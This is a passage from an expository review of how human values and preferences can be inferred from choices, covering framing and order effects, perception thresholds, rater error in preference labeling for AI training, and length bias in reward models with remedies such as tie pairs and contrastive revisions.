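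People disagree about cases like the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which gamble it was rational to choose. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even when most people agree, they could all be making the same mistake, since many biases were discovered only recently.

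De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer values from other values offers a third kind of evidence. The proposal comes with a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over other outcomes x.

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from x. Suppose a buyer is allergic to nuts. If nuts raise the chance of a reaction from 0 to 10%, and avoiding a reaction is worth £20 to the buyer, the impact is −£2. An observer who knows about the allergy could predict that the buyer will pay £2 less for the bar with nuts, and would have good reason to call the difference a preference.

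The wheel's number has no such effect on anything else the viewer cares about, so for the £2 to reflect a value, the viewer would have to value the number for its own sake. That looks suspicious, but people can also like the flavor of nuts for its own sake. To tell the two cases apart, we still have to judge that people care about flavors and not about numbers on wheels.

The approach also leaves open what to do about values that depend on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI system should help someone smoke if they value smoking only because they think it is nearly harmless.

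### Choices that no context reverses

Economists meet the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, draw conclusions only where a person's choices agree. They separate the options in a choice from its *ancillary conditions*, such as an anchor, a default, or the way the options are presented. These features may affect the choice, but the evaluator does not treat them as relevant to the person's welfare. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

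If the wheel is an ancillary condition, the viewer is better off buying the chocolate at 50p and not buying it at £5, because they would make the same choice at each price after either number. At £2 their choice depends on the wheel, so it doesn't show which option is better for them. The same is true for prices between £1 and £3. If the wheel had no influence, this range would shrink to a single price at which the viewer is indifferent.

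Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule never ranks options in a circle. They also prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices decides fewer comparisons. Their rule can still leave many comparisons undecided. For example, a shopper might pick strawberry jam whenever only one other flavor is on offer, but buy nothing when there are thirty. The rule then allows either strawberry jam or nothing as the best choice from the thirty.

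To apply the rule, someone must decide what counts as an ancillary condition. If every detail of a situation belonged to the option, no option would ever appear twice and choices would be useless as a guide. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision on the person's behalf. The bar would still contain nuts, so nuts belong to the option. The wheel influenced how the viewer chose, so it is an ancillary condition. Hunger affects how the person will experience the food, so it is relevant to welfare. An insult from the seller is harder to classify, because it is part of both the choosing and the experience. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may classify such conditions differently.

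Thoma (2021) discusses the economist Robert Sugden's objection that most attempts to correct for context in this field assume a rational agent inside each person with hidden, consistent preferences. Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they define welfare by the choices themselves, not by anything the choices reveal. That definition is a reasonable basis for policy, but adopting it means giving up on using the choices as evidence of what the person values.

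### Inferring preferences from two defaults

To apply that rule, a researcher needs to know what the same person would do under different conditions, but most data contain only one choice per person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what such data can still show about a group. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising. 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out.

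Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

1. *Frame separability*: the default does not affect which option a person prefers.
2. *Frame exogeneity*: the default a person faces is unrelated to how they would choose under either one, as it would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
3. *The consistency principle*: a person who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
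4. *Frame monotonicity*: if the default changes people's choices, it moves all of them in the same direction.

By the fourth assumption, nobody shares only when they have to opt in. The 40% who opt in would therefore also share under the other default, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the other default. The remaining 25% follow the default:

| Group | Must opt in | Must opt out | Share of customers |
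|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | Share | Share | 40% |
| Never share | Refuse | Refuse | 35% |
| Follow the default | Refuse | Share | 25% |

So 75% of customers choose consistently, and 53% of those (40/75) prefer to share their data. We can't infer the preferences of the other 25% from their choices. Between 40% and 65% of all customers therefore prefer sharing, depending on how many of that 25% do.

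The share of default-followers who prefer sharing may not be 53%, as it is among people who chose consistently. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees who were sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer joining the plan than those who chose consistently, so the consistent employees were not typical.

Researchers can learn about the others by changing how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for example by putting some of them under time pressure. Suppose that among hurried customers only 30% always share and 32% never do. Time pressure has then moved 10% of customers from always sharing to following the default, and 3% from never sharing to following the default. Of these customers, 10/13, or 77%, prefer sharing. This estimate leaves out anyone who follows the default even with plenty of time.

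The result depends heavily on monotonicity. If 35% of customers resented being steered and did the opposite of the default, only 5% would always share, none would always refuse, and 60% would follow the default. The company would still see the same 40% and 65%. Without the fourth assumption, the share of customers who prefer sharing could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. It is hard to believe that 35% of customers would defy a default, but order and wording could easily push different people in different directions.

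The consistency principle fails when people make the same mistake under both defaults. For example, customers who don't realize what the company could learn from their data might share it under either default, even though sharing isn't what they prefer.

Frame separability fails if the "frame" itself matters to people. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Suppose that 40% of people choose ice cream in winter and 65% in summer. By the same arithmetic, a researcher would classify 25% of people as inconsistent, although they want different things in different seasons. The researcher could not detect this mistake from the percentages alone. The privacy example could fail in a similar way if customers took an opt-out policy as a sign that the company is careless with data, and so came to want more privacy.

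### How much wording changes moral judgments

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem is the standard example of framing in moral judgment. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One version offers a choice between a program that will save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programs by the number of deaths, so under the first program 400 people will die. In the first version 72% of people chose the certain outcome, but in the second only 22% did.

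*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. Among experiments that gave the two wordings to different people, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced it to 0.22. When people are evenly divided on a judgment, an effect of 0.22 is a difference of about 9 percentage points, so the 50-point difference in the disease problem is much larger than is typical.

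McDonald and colleagues criticize an earlier review for inferring from a difference of about 20 points that 80% of people's judgments were unaffected. Under Goldin and Reck's method, if the wording shifts everyone it affects in the same direction (monotonicity), the disease results imply that 50% of people change their answer with the wording and that 44% of the others prefer the certain program. Without that assumption, anywhere from 50% to 94% could be changing their answer, and some of them would have changed it even if the wording had stayed the same.

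Some researchers question whether the two wordings mean the same thing. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. The two groups would then have different beliefs about the programs, and the difference between their answers would not reflect a bias.

According to *Moral judgment reloaded*, people lean toward inaction when a dilemma uses the word "kill" and toward action when it emphasizes "save". The researchers therefore removed both words from the final question in every dilemma. In one, they asked about throwing an injured person out of an aircraft to keep the others in the air.

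Deciding that a feature is a frame doesn't settle which answer to believe. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reports an experiment in which 152 native speakers of Chinese read moral dilemmas in Chinese or English. In the footbridge case, 9.7% of those who read it in Chinese and 22.2% of those who read it in English found it acceptable to push the man, though the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = 0.044). Language made no difference when the choice was to divert a trolley. Hardly anyone thinks that the language of a question affects whether it is right to push someone off a bridge. But English may have dulled people's moral feelings, or it may have helped them think about the numbers, and these two explanations support different answers.

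### How order changes the second answer

When the same person judges both situations in a contrast, the first answer may affect the second. People tend to approve of diverting the trolley if they consider that case first, and to disapprove if they have just considered the footbridge case.

Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested this with pairs of legal cases in five studies with 1,023 people. In the first study, a hospital patient wanted to end his life there so that his organs could save two people. The two versions were essentially identical except that the patient had multiple sclerosis in one and long-term depression in the other. In their first case, 61 of 98 people granted the request when the patient had multiple sclerosis, and 21 of 101 did when he had depression. Order cannot explain this difference, because none of them had seen the other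 version yet.

Across the studies, the order of the cases changed people's answers to one case in a pair and left their answers to the other stable. If people were merely trying to look consistent, both answers should have moved toward each other, but some moved further from the answer to the previous case. Perhaps the first case draws attention to something people would otherwise overlook in the second. But when Troop and Lagnado highlighted the relevant information in other ways, they did not get the same effect.

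If the first case does point out something important, the second answer may be the better guide to a person's values. Some philosophers interpret order effects roughly this way. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* notes that Kumar and Campbell cite three studies of order effects as evidence that people revise their moral opinions by reasoning about consistency. Other writers treat the same effects as a sign that moral judgments are unreliable.

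A researcher can randomize the order and compare only people's first answers, as in the figures for the two patients. This removes the influence of the other case, but it discards each person's second answer, which would show directly who switches. Order also matters within a single case. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* describes an experiment that varied whether people learned first what an offender had intended or how badly the victim was hurt. Someone who edits one fact in a description should therefore keep that fact in the same place.

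### Hypothetical and real choices

Most of these experiments use imaginary cases. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets compared an imaginary dilemma with a real one in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). Participants saw a cage with five mice and another with one. They believed that the five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and they could press a button to send it to the single mouse instead. (No mouse received a shock.) Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read about the situation said they would. People's answers to other imaginary dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

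Participants who faced the real choice thought that their decision had consequences, which is a reason to trust that choice, but the two versions also differed in other ways. People in the laboratory could see the animals, had a deadline, and knew that an experimenter would learn what they did. Some may also have suspected that the shock was fake. To find out whether the stakes made the difference, a researcher would have to keep the cages, the deadline and the experimenter, and tell only half of the participants that the shock was real.

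## When people cannot see, judge or act on the difference

Even a choice with real stakes reveals a value only if the person can respond to what changed. The emergency-room doctor discussed earlier wants to treat anyone with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. Two patients differ only in their ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which puts one patient's risk at 8% and the other's at 12%. The doctor sends both home. Perhaps the difference between the recordings was too small to notice. Perhaps the doctor noticed it but didn't know that it raises the risk by half. Or perhaps the doctor knew this but had no free bed. In each case, an observer could wrongly conclude that the doctor thinks a 12% risk is not worth treating.

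Limited skill can also cause a switch without any change in the person's values. Suppose that a man and a woman each have a 12% risk. The man has chest pain, and the woman has nausea and back pain, which the doctor hasn't learned to connect with the heart. The doctor treats only the man. If the doctor underestimates every woman's risk by half in this way, the treatment threshold estimated separately for each group would be 10% for men and 20% for women. Better training would remove this gap, even though it looks like less concern for women's lives.

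A researcher can test for each limit by removing it without changing the patients. The researcher can highlight the change in the ECG, state the risk, or free a bed. If the doctor now treats the patient at 12%, that limit was probably the reason for the earlier decision. The result of highlighting is the hardest to interpret, because highlighting also suggests that the change is important.

### Differences too small to notice

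Psychologists describe the limits of perception with the *just-noticeable difference*, often defined as the difference people detect in 75% of trials. For many sensations, it is roughly proportional to the starting level. Someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams will need about 20 extra grams to notice a change from 1,000.

In 1956, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce worked out how such limits affect preferences. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, with the sugar increasing by a hundredth of a cube per cup, from one cube to five. A drinker who can't taste the difference between neighboring cups is indifferent between them, but may strongly prefer the first cup to the last. Indifference is therefore not transitive, although standard theories of utility assume that it is.

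Luce called this kind of ordering a *semiorder*. In the simplest version, a person prefers x to y only if V(x) exceeds V(y) by more than a threshold t, and is indifferent if the two values differ by t or less. Preference remains transitive, because if V(x) exceeds V(y) by more than t and V(y) exceeds V(z) by more than t, then V(x) exceeds V(z) by more than 2t.

The household robot shows how small steps can add up. Suppose that its owner likes slow movements and can't notice a difference of 0.5 meters per second or less. An engineer raises the speed from 2 to 5 meters per second in ten steps of 0.3:

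| Speeds compared | Difference | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 2.3 | 0.3 | No preference |
| 2.3 and 2.6 | 0.3 | No preference |
| Each later step, up to 4.7 and 5.0 | 0.3 | No preference |
| 2.0 and 2.6 | 0.6 | Prefers 2.0 |
| 2.0 and 5.0 | 3.0 | Prefers 2.0 |

An engineer who asks the owner to compare each version only with the previous one hears "no preference" ten times and ends up with a robot the owner dislikes. Asking the owner to compare each version with the original as well would reveal the problem at the second step.

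Comparisons with a third option can also show an order between two options that seem the same. The owner can't tell 2.0 from 2.3, but prefers 2.0 to 2.6 and has no preference between 2.3 and 2.6. So 2.0 must be at least slightly better than 2.3.

Real thresholds are less sharp than this. In the logit choice model, even a tiny difference shifts people's choices slightly, so enough answers would reveal it, whereas no number of answers would reveal a difference below a sharp threshold. The format of the question can also hide small differences. The raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer that two responses were "about the same", which let them report indifference but lost any slight leaning that a forced choice might have recorded.

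### Inferring values from a doctor who overlooks evidence

An observer can sometimes allow for a person's limits. Laidlaw and Russell, whose threshold result assumed an ideal decision maker, also consider a doctor who can follow only some rules, such as rules based on blood pressure and heart rate. Here is an invented example in which the doctor looks only at blood pressure:

| Blood pressure | ECG | Share of blood pressure group | Risk | Decision |
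|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Normal | 75% | 4% | Treat |
| Low | Abnormal | 25% | 48% | Treat |
| Normal | Normal | 75% | 2% | Send home |
| Normal | Abnormal | 25% | 26% | Send home |

If the observer assumes that the doctor uses the whole record, no threshold fits, because the doctor treats patients with a 4% risk and sends home patients with a 26% risk. An observer who knows that the doctor ignores the ECG can use the average risk in each blood pressure group, which is 15% for low and 8% for normal. The doctor's threshold then lies between 8% and 15%.

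Laidlaw and Russell prove that this approach works more generally if the observer knows which rules the doctor can follow and the doctor uses the best of them. They replace each patient's risk with an *induced* probability, the threshold at which the best available rule stops treating that patient. This requires that raising the threshold never starts treatment for any patient, which is true of rules based on a fixed part of the evidence. The formula for the number of decisions is the same as for an ideal doctor, except that f is now the density of patients whose induced probability is near the threshold. With only two levels of blood pressure, no patient's induced probability is near the threshold, so observing more decisions would not narrow the range of 8% to 15%.

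If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the decisions have to reveal that as well. In the table they rule out a doctor who reads the ECG, since such a doctor would not treat at 4% and send home at 26%. But in other data, two doctors who use different evidence and have different thresholds might make almost the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell therefore add a smoothness condition. For a doctor with threshold c, let D(c) be the smallest share of patients on whom the doctor's rule disagrees with any best rule based on some other set of evidence. The condition is that for every other threshold c′,

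D(c′) ≤ (1 + α|c′ − c|) × D(c),

where α is a constant. So if a rule based on other evidence nearly matches the doctor's decisions at the doctor's own threshold, there must also be a near match at other thresholds. Without this condition, there are cases in which no number of decisions identifies c. Even with it, the guarantee requires more data. For high precision, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the number of decisions, where it only doubled before.

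Both results depend on a specific account of the doctor's limits. Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, several thresholds can fit even unlimited data. They also argue that uncertain cases reveal more about these limits than obvious ones do. When the right decision is obvious, a doctor can only err at random or be wrong every time, but uncertain cases can show which evidence the doctor ignores or gives too much weight.

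### Short foresight and false beliefs

Some models infer a person's values and limits together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modeled people walking to a place to eat who might falsely believe that a restaurant is open, or give in to temptation when they pass a doughnut shop. Their program simulates many combinations of tastes, beliefs and self-control, and gives more weight to those that would produce the observed route. Other models also estimate how many steps ahead a person plans.

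A chess example shows how much these models have to assume. A player takes a pawn and, two moves later, loses a queen as a result. Suppose that the observer assigns these probabilities to taking the pawn:

| Player | Chance of taking the pawn |
|---|---|
| Wants to win, short foresight | 90% |
| Wants to win, long foresight | 5% |
| Wants to lose, short foresight | 10% |
| Wants to lose, long foresight | 90% |

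Short and long foresight are equally likely at the start. If the observer is initially 95% sure that the player wants to win, taking the pawn raises the probability of short foresight from 50% to 90%. If the observer initially considers winning and losing equally likely as aims, the same move raises the probability of short foresight and the probability that the player wants to lose to only 51% each. The move is informative about foresight only if the observer already has a good idea of what the player wants, as we would expect from the earlier impossibility result on values and planning.

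A situation contrast can help separate short foresight from a wish to lose. If the opponent could take the queen on the next move, a player with short foresight who wants to win would leave the pawn alone, and one who wants to lose would still take it. This works in chess because a loss counts the same whenever it comes. Elsewhere, people may care less about distant outcomes and so behave much like people who can't foresee them. Telling the person about the later consequence separates these two explanations better than moving the consequence closer. Telling people the facts also works as a test for false beliefs. If someone changes direction on learning that the noodle shop is closed, they were probably mistaken about its opening hours.

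### How often raters miss errors

When people label preference pairs for AI training, an error in one of two otherwise identical responses can influence the label only if the rater finds it. The closest evidence on how often raters find such errors comes from people checking a single piece of work. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in AI-generated ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% off by three and 55% off by four. They also rarely revised their own ratings, so even an error that raters notice might not affect the labels.

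More time and money don't necessarily help people catch errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in AI-written summaries, even with unlimited time. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked values that an AI system had suggested. When the suggestion came from the wrong cell of the right table, such as one for another year, they corrected it about 77% of the time. They spent almost as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), and paying them for performance did not help.

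A second look seems to help people find errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that when people reviewed translations with errors already marked, their main change was to mark errors that had been missed, even when they had done the first marking themselves.

Pointing out the differences may help too. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge answers about long videos, underlined every difference between the two answers in a pair and retrieved the relevant moments of the video. With three raters per pair, the majority chose the intended answer in 147 of 152 pairs, but this result doesn't show how much the underlining helped.

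Comparing two responses is often easier than scoring each one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality and asked practicing attorneys to judge them. The attorneys' choices between two documents matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% when they scored documents against a list of criteria. Comparing also took less than half as long as scoring. Some of the third of comparisons that went against the intended order may have been reasonable disagreements, because the instructions to the model defined that order and an attorney might have good reasons to prefer the supposedly worse document.

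People can also lose track of a choice after making it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then explain each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person, who had chosen between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

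The explanation page did not show the two responses side by side, so this experiment tested memory more than the ability to see a difference. The result is still a problem for researchers who want to check a choice by asking for reasons, because people can sincerely explain a choice they never made.

### Expert agreement on close comparisons

Experts disagree most when the options are close. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons between summaries and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed together.

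Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, examined a harder kind of judgment. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair:

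| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

The last row contains fewer than 20 preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate 77% agreement for their final set of 92 pairs, which met the same two conditions but included proposals written for different prompts. This figure covers only pairs in which one researcher saw a clear difference. Across all pairs, including close ones, agreement was hardly better than chance.

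The recorded discussions suggest why. Baig and colleagues used language models to sort the disagreements by cause:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| One didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
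| It was unclear how far a proposal answered the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements were about trade-off weights. More than half came from differences in reading, knowledge or expectations about facts. A model trained on the raw scores would treat all the disagreements as differences in what the researchers value.

A reader who commented on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is too little time to form a considered opinion. That seems right, and more time would probably reduce the misreadings. It would do less to resolve the different expectations, which nobody can settle without running the experiments.

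Developers often deal with low agreement by discarding uncertain answers. *TASTE* kept only confident judgments with a large gap in scores, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where people called one response "much better". This produces cleaner labels but, like discarding unstable answers, removes many of the most useful comparisons.

Removing unreliable people can also change the results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluded the most inconsistent raters from existing data on how harmful people consider different prompts. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train AI systems on people's judgments.) The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The averages would probably have moved much less if the inconsistent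 raters had only added random noise.

### What people judge when they compare behavior

Even raters who notice every difference may not be judging what the developer assumes. Developers sometimes show people two short clips of a robot or a simulated car and ask which is better. They usually assume that people compare *partial return*, the total reward earned during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible decisions.

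In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose that a crash costs 10 points and a scrape costs 1. When actions have predictable results, regret is the best total available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward during the clip and the best total available at the end:

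| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best total available at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward during the clip (partial return) | 0 | −1 |
| Best total available at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

In the logit model, someone who compares partial return picks the car heading for the wall 73% of the time. Someone who compares regret picks the escaping car more than 99.9% of the time, as most people presumably would. A developer who wrongly assumes partial return would have to conclude from that choice that the person likes scraping walls.

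Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a simple driving game and found that regret predicted them better. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better driving. The distinction matters less for chatbots trained on single responses than for AI agents that take many steps.

The regret model assumes that raters can recognize the best decision when they see it, which is less plausible when they lack expertise. Someone who knows little about chess may prefer a clip of a player capturing a pawn to one of the player setting up a win. This preference reflects their skill at chess rather than what they want from the game.

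### Training raters to fit the model

Developers can change the model to fit the raters, or they can try to change how the raters answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, revised in April 2026, tried the second approach with a delivery game. Each move cost a point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. Everyone learned these rules before comparing clips. Some people also received help or instructions meant to make them judge by partial return or by regret:

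| Intervention | People per group | Moved choices toward partial return | Moved choices toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly | No significant change |

For the last intervention, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used "Which path do you prefer?" as the neutral question. In the alternatives, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making. They suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out.

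Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would prefer "to start with", hoping they would judge each path by its results, including luck. The question instead moved people significantly toward judging by regret, which ignores luck.

Choices that fit the assumed model better did not always lead to better estimates of what people valued. When people learned to calculate partial return and then judged clips from the same game, their choices fit the partial-return model much better than the control group's. But the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to that model, which can fail to identify the right reward function even from unlimited data.

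The researchers describe their aim as changing how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. The experiment is good evidence about expression because the researchers set the scoring rules and therefore knew what a correct estimate would look like. But it can't show whether training would change people's own values, since the participants were applying a scoring system they had been given.

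Whether training people helps to measure their preferences or changes them probably depends on what it teaches. Teaching people to notice that a car is about to crash helps them apply values they already have, but teaching them what "helpful" means may replace their values with the developer's. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A shared definition would make the two agree more often, but it would also hide that they want different things from a chatbot.

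Some evidence suggests that the way researchers collect choices can change later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people chose between two faces, and those who didn't notice that their choice had been swapped carried the new preference into later choices. In another experiment, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

Researchers could check this by randomly assigning raters to training in partial return or in regret, using tasks in which the raters have values of their own, and then fitting each group's choices with the matching model. If both groups' reward functions ranked new behavior the same way, the training probably changed only how people expressed their preferences. If the rankings differed, either the training had changed what people wanted or at least one model was wrong. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could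 have the raters make choices with real consequences some weeks later, without any instructions about how to judge.

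## Training reward models on minimally different pairs

A preference label records which of two responses someone preferred, but not why. Two freely written responses may differ in accuracy, length, tone and layout, and a reward model has to infer from the labels which of these differences mattered. Machine learning researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem.

Instructions to annotators can make it harder to infer from a label why one response was preferred. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human judgments, annotators should call a response "better" if it is misleading but the other is completely wrong, and also if both are correct but it is significantly clearer or better formatted.

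Length is the best-documented example of a feature that reward models mistakenly reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the preferred responses in preference datasets are disproportionately the longer ones, and that reward models score longer responses higher regardless of content quality. Training an AI system with such a reward model can greatly amplify a slight skew toward length in the original data.

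### How length takes credit for accuracy

Suppose people care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate response 88% of the time, which corresponds to an advantage of 2 in the logit model. The more accurate response is also longer in 80% of pairs. The reward model can measure length exactly, but it identifies the more accurate response in only 75% of pairs, and its mistakes are unrelated to length.

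Each factor is coded as 1 if it favors the first response and −1 if it favors the second. The true weights are then 2 for accuracy and 0 for length. But a reward model trained on unlimited data of this kind gives a weight of 0.66 to its own estimate of accuracy and 0.87 to length, because length predicts accuracy better than that estimate does in these data. When the two conflict, the reward model scores the longer response higher.

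If the reward model could measure accuracy perfectly, length would add no information and its weight would be zero. The problem arises because length correlates with accuracy and the model measures accuracy imperfectly, and adding more pairs of the same kind changes neither of these.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on preference pairs. A common method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), treats the change in a response's probability as its reward:

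r = β log(π(response) / π₀(response)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. DPO puts the difference between the two rewards into the logit formula, so it can misplace credit in the same way. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, trace the problem to two properties of the data. Preferred responses may be longer on average, and differences in length may correlate with differences in features that people care about.

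Researchers can add pairs that break the correlation, but the kind of pair matters. The next table continues the example. In the second row, the responses in each added pair have the same length but differ in accuracy. In the third, the added pairs are *ties*, in which the responses are equally accurate but differ in length, and each counts as preferred half the time.

| Training data | Weight on accuracy reading | Weight on length | Picks the more accurate response, in pairs like the original data | Picks the more accurate response, when length is unrelated to accuracy |
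|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 80% | 50% |
| Ordinary pairs and as many of equal length | 0.74 | 0.87 | 80% | 50% |
| Ordinary pairs and as many ties | 0.71 | 0.38 | 75% | 75% |

The pairs of equal length contain no information about the weight on length, so it stays where it was. Ties lower it directly, and about one tie for every four ordinary pairs would be enough for the accuracy reading to outweigh length. (The example assumes that the accuracy reading never improves. A real reward model might learn to read accuracy better from pairs of equal length, since nothing else in them predicts the label.)

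Training with ties also makes the reward model slightly worse on data like the original. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar result from practice. Balancing the response lengths in a dataset made scores less dependent on length, but it lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

### The causal assumptions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, compare preference data to a medical trial. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. A reward model has to predict the outcome of treatments that nobody has received, which is possible under these assumptions:

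- *Consistency*: the recorded label is the one this person would give to this pair.
- *Unconfoundedness*: which pairs a person sees is unrelated to how they would judge them.
- *Latent sufficiency*: a limited set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and tone, captures everything about the texts that affects their value.
- *Latent positivity*: every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

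The last assumption fails when two features always occur together, as waiting time and children did in the kidney committee example. Near-failures also do damage. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and simulated a judge who gave the first a weight of one quarter and the second a weight of three quarters. They trained reward models on data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new pairs:

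| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would miss most of the problem. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset, which is popular, is 0.63.

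Minimal edits help with latent positivity because they can create rare combinations, such as a response that is complete but short. They don't help with unconfoundedness, which depends on who judges which pairs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor jargon in answers to niche questions, no matter who asks.

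In a test of this problem, some simulated users judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When all the helpfulness judgments in training came from requests for assistance, and all the harmlessness judgments from attempts to elicit harmful behavior, three reward model designs all failed to generalize, scoring below 55% on pairs that combined one group's prompts with the other group's goal. The direct remedy is to assign prompts to people at random, whether or not the responses are minimally different.

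Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also expect the effect of an edit to depend on the task. An ideal summary is more concise than an ideal piece of creative writing, so shortening a response could improve one and spoil the other. They recommend that researchers systematically vary the features of responses instead of collecting preferences passively.

### Revising a response

The simplest way to get two similar responses is to make one by editing the other. D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions) in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, answered a prompt. GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, then revised the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. They treated the revision as the preferred response. One revision kept the outline of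 an answer about Paris but corrected a count of restaurants from two to three.

The researchers compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts, and trained the model on each dataset with five methods. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, over the original model's score of 41% on a test of hard questions with known answers.

| How the pair arose | Words in common | Best gain with any method | Gain with DPO |
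|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises the model's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two answers by the model | 39% | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4 picks between answers by other models | 18% | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer, which counts as better | 24% | 2.45 | −5.00 |

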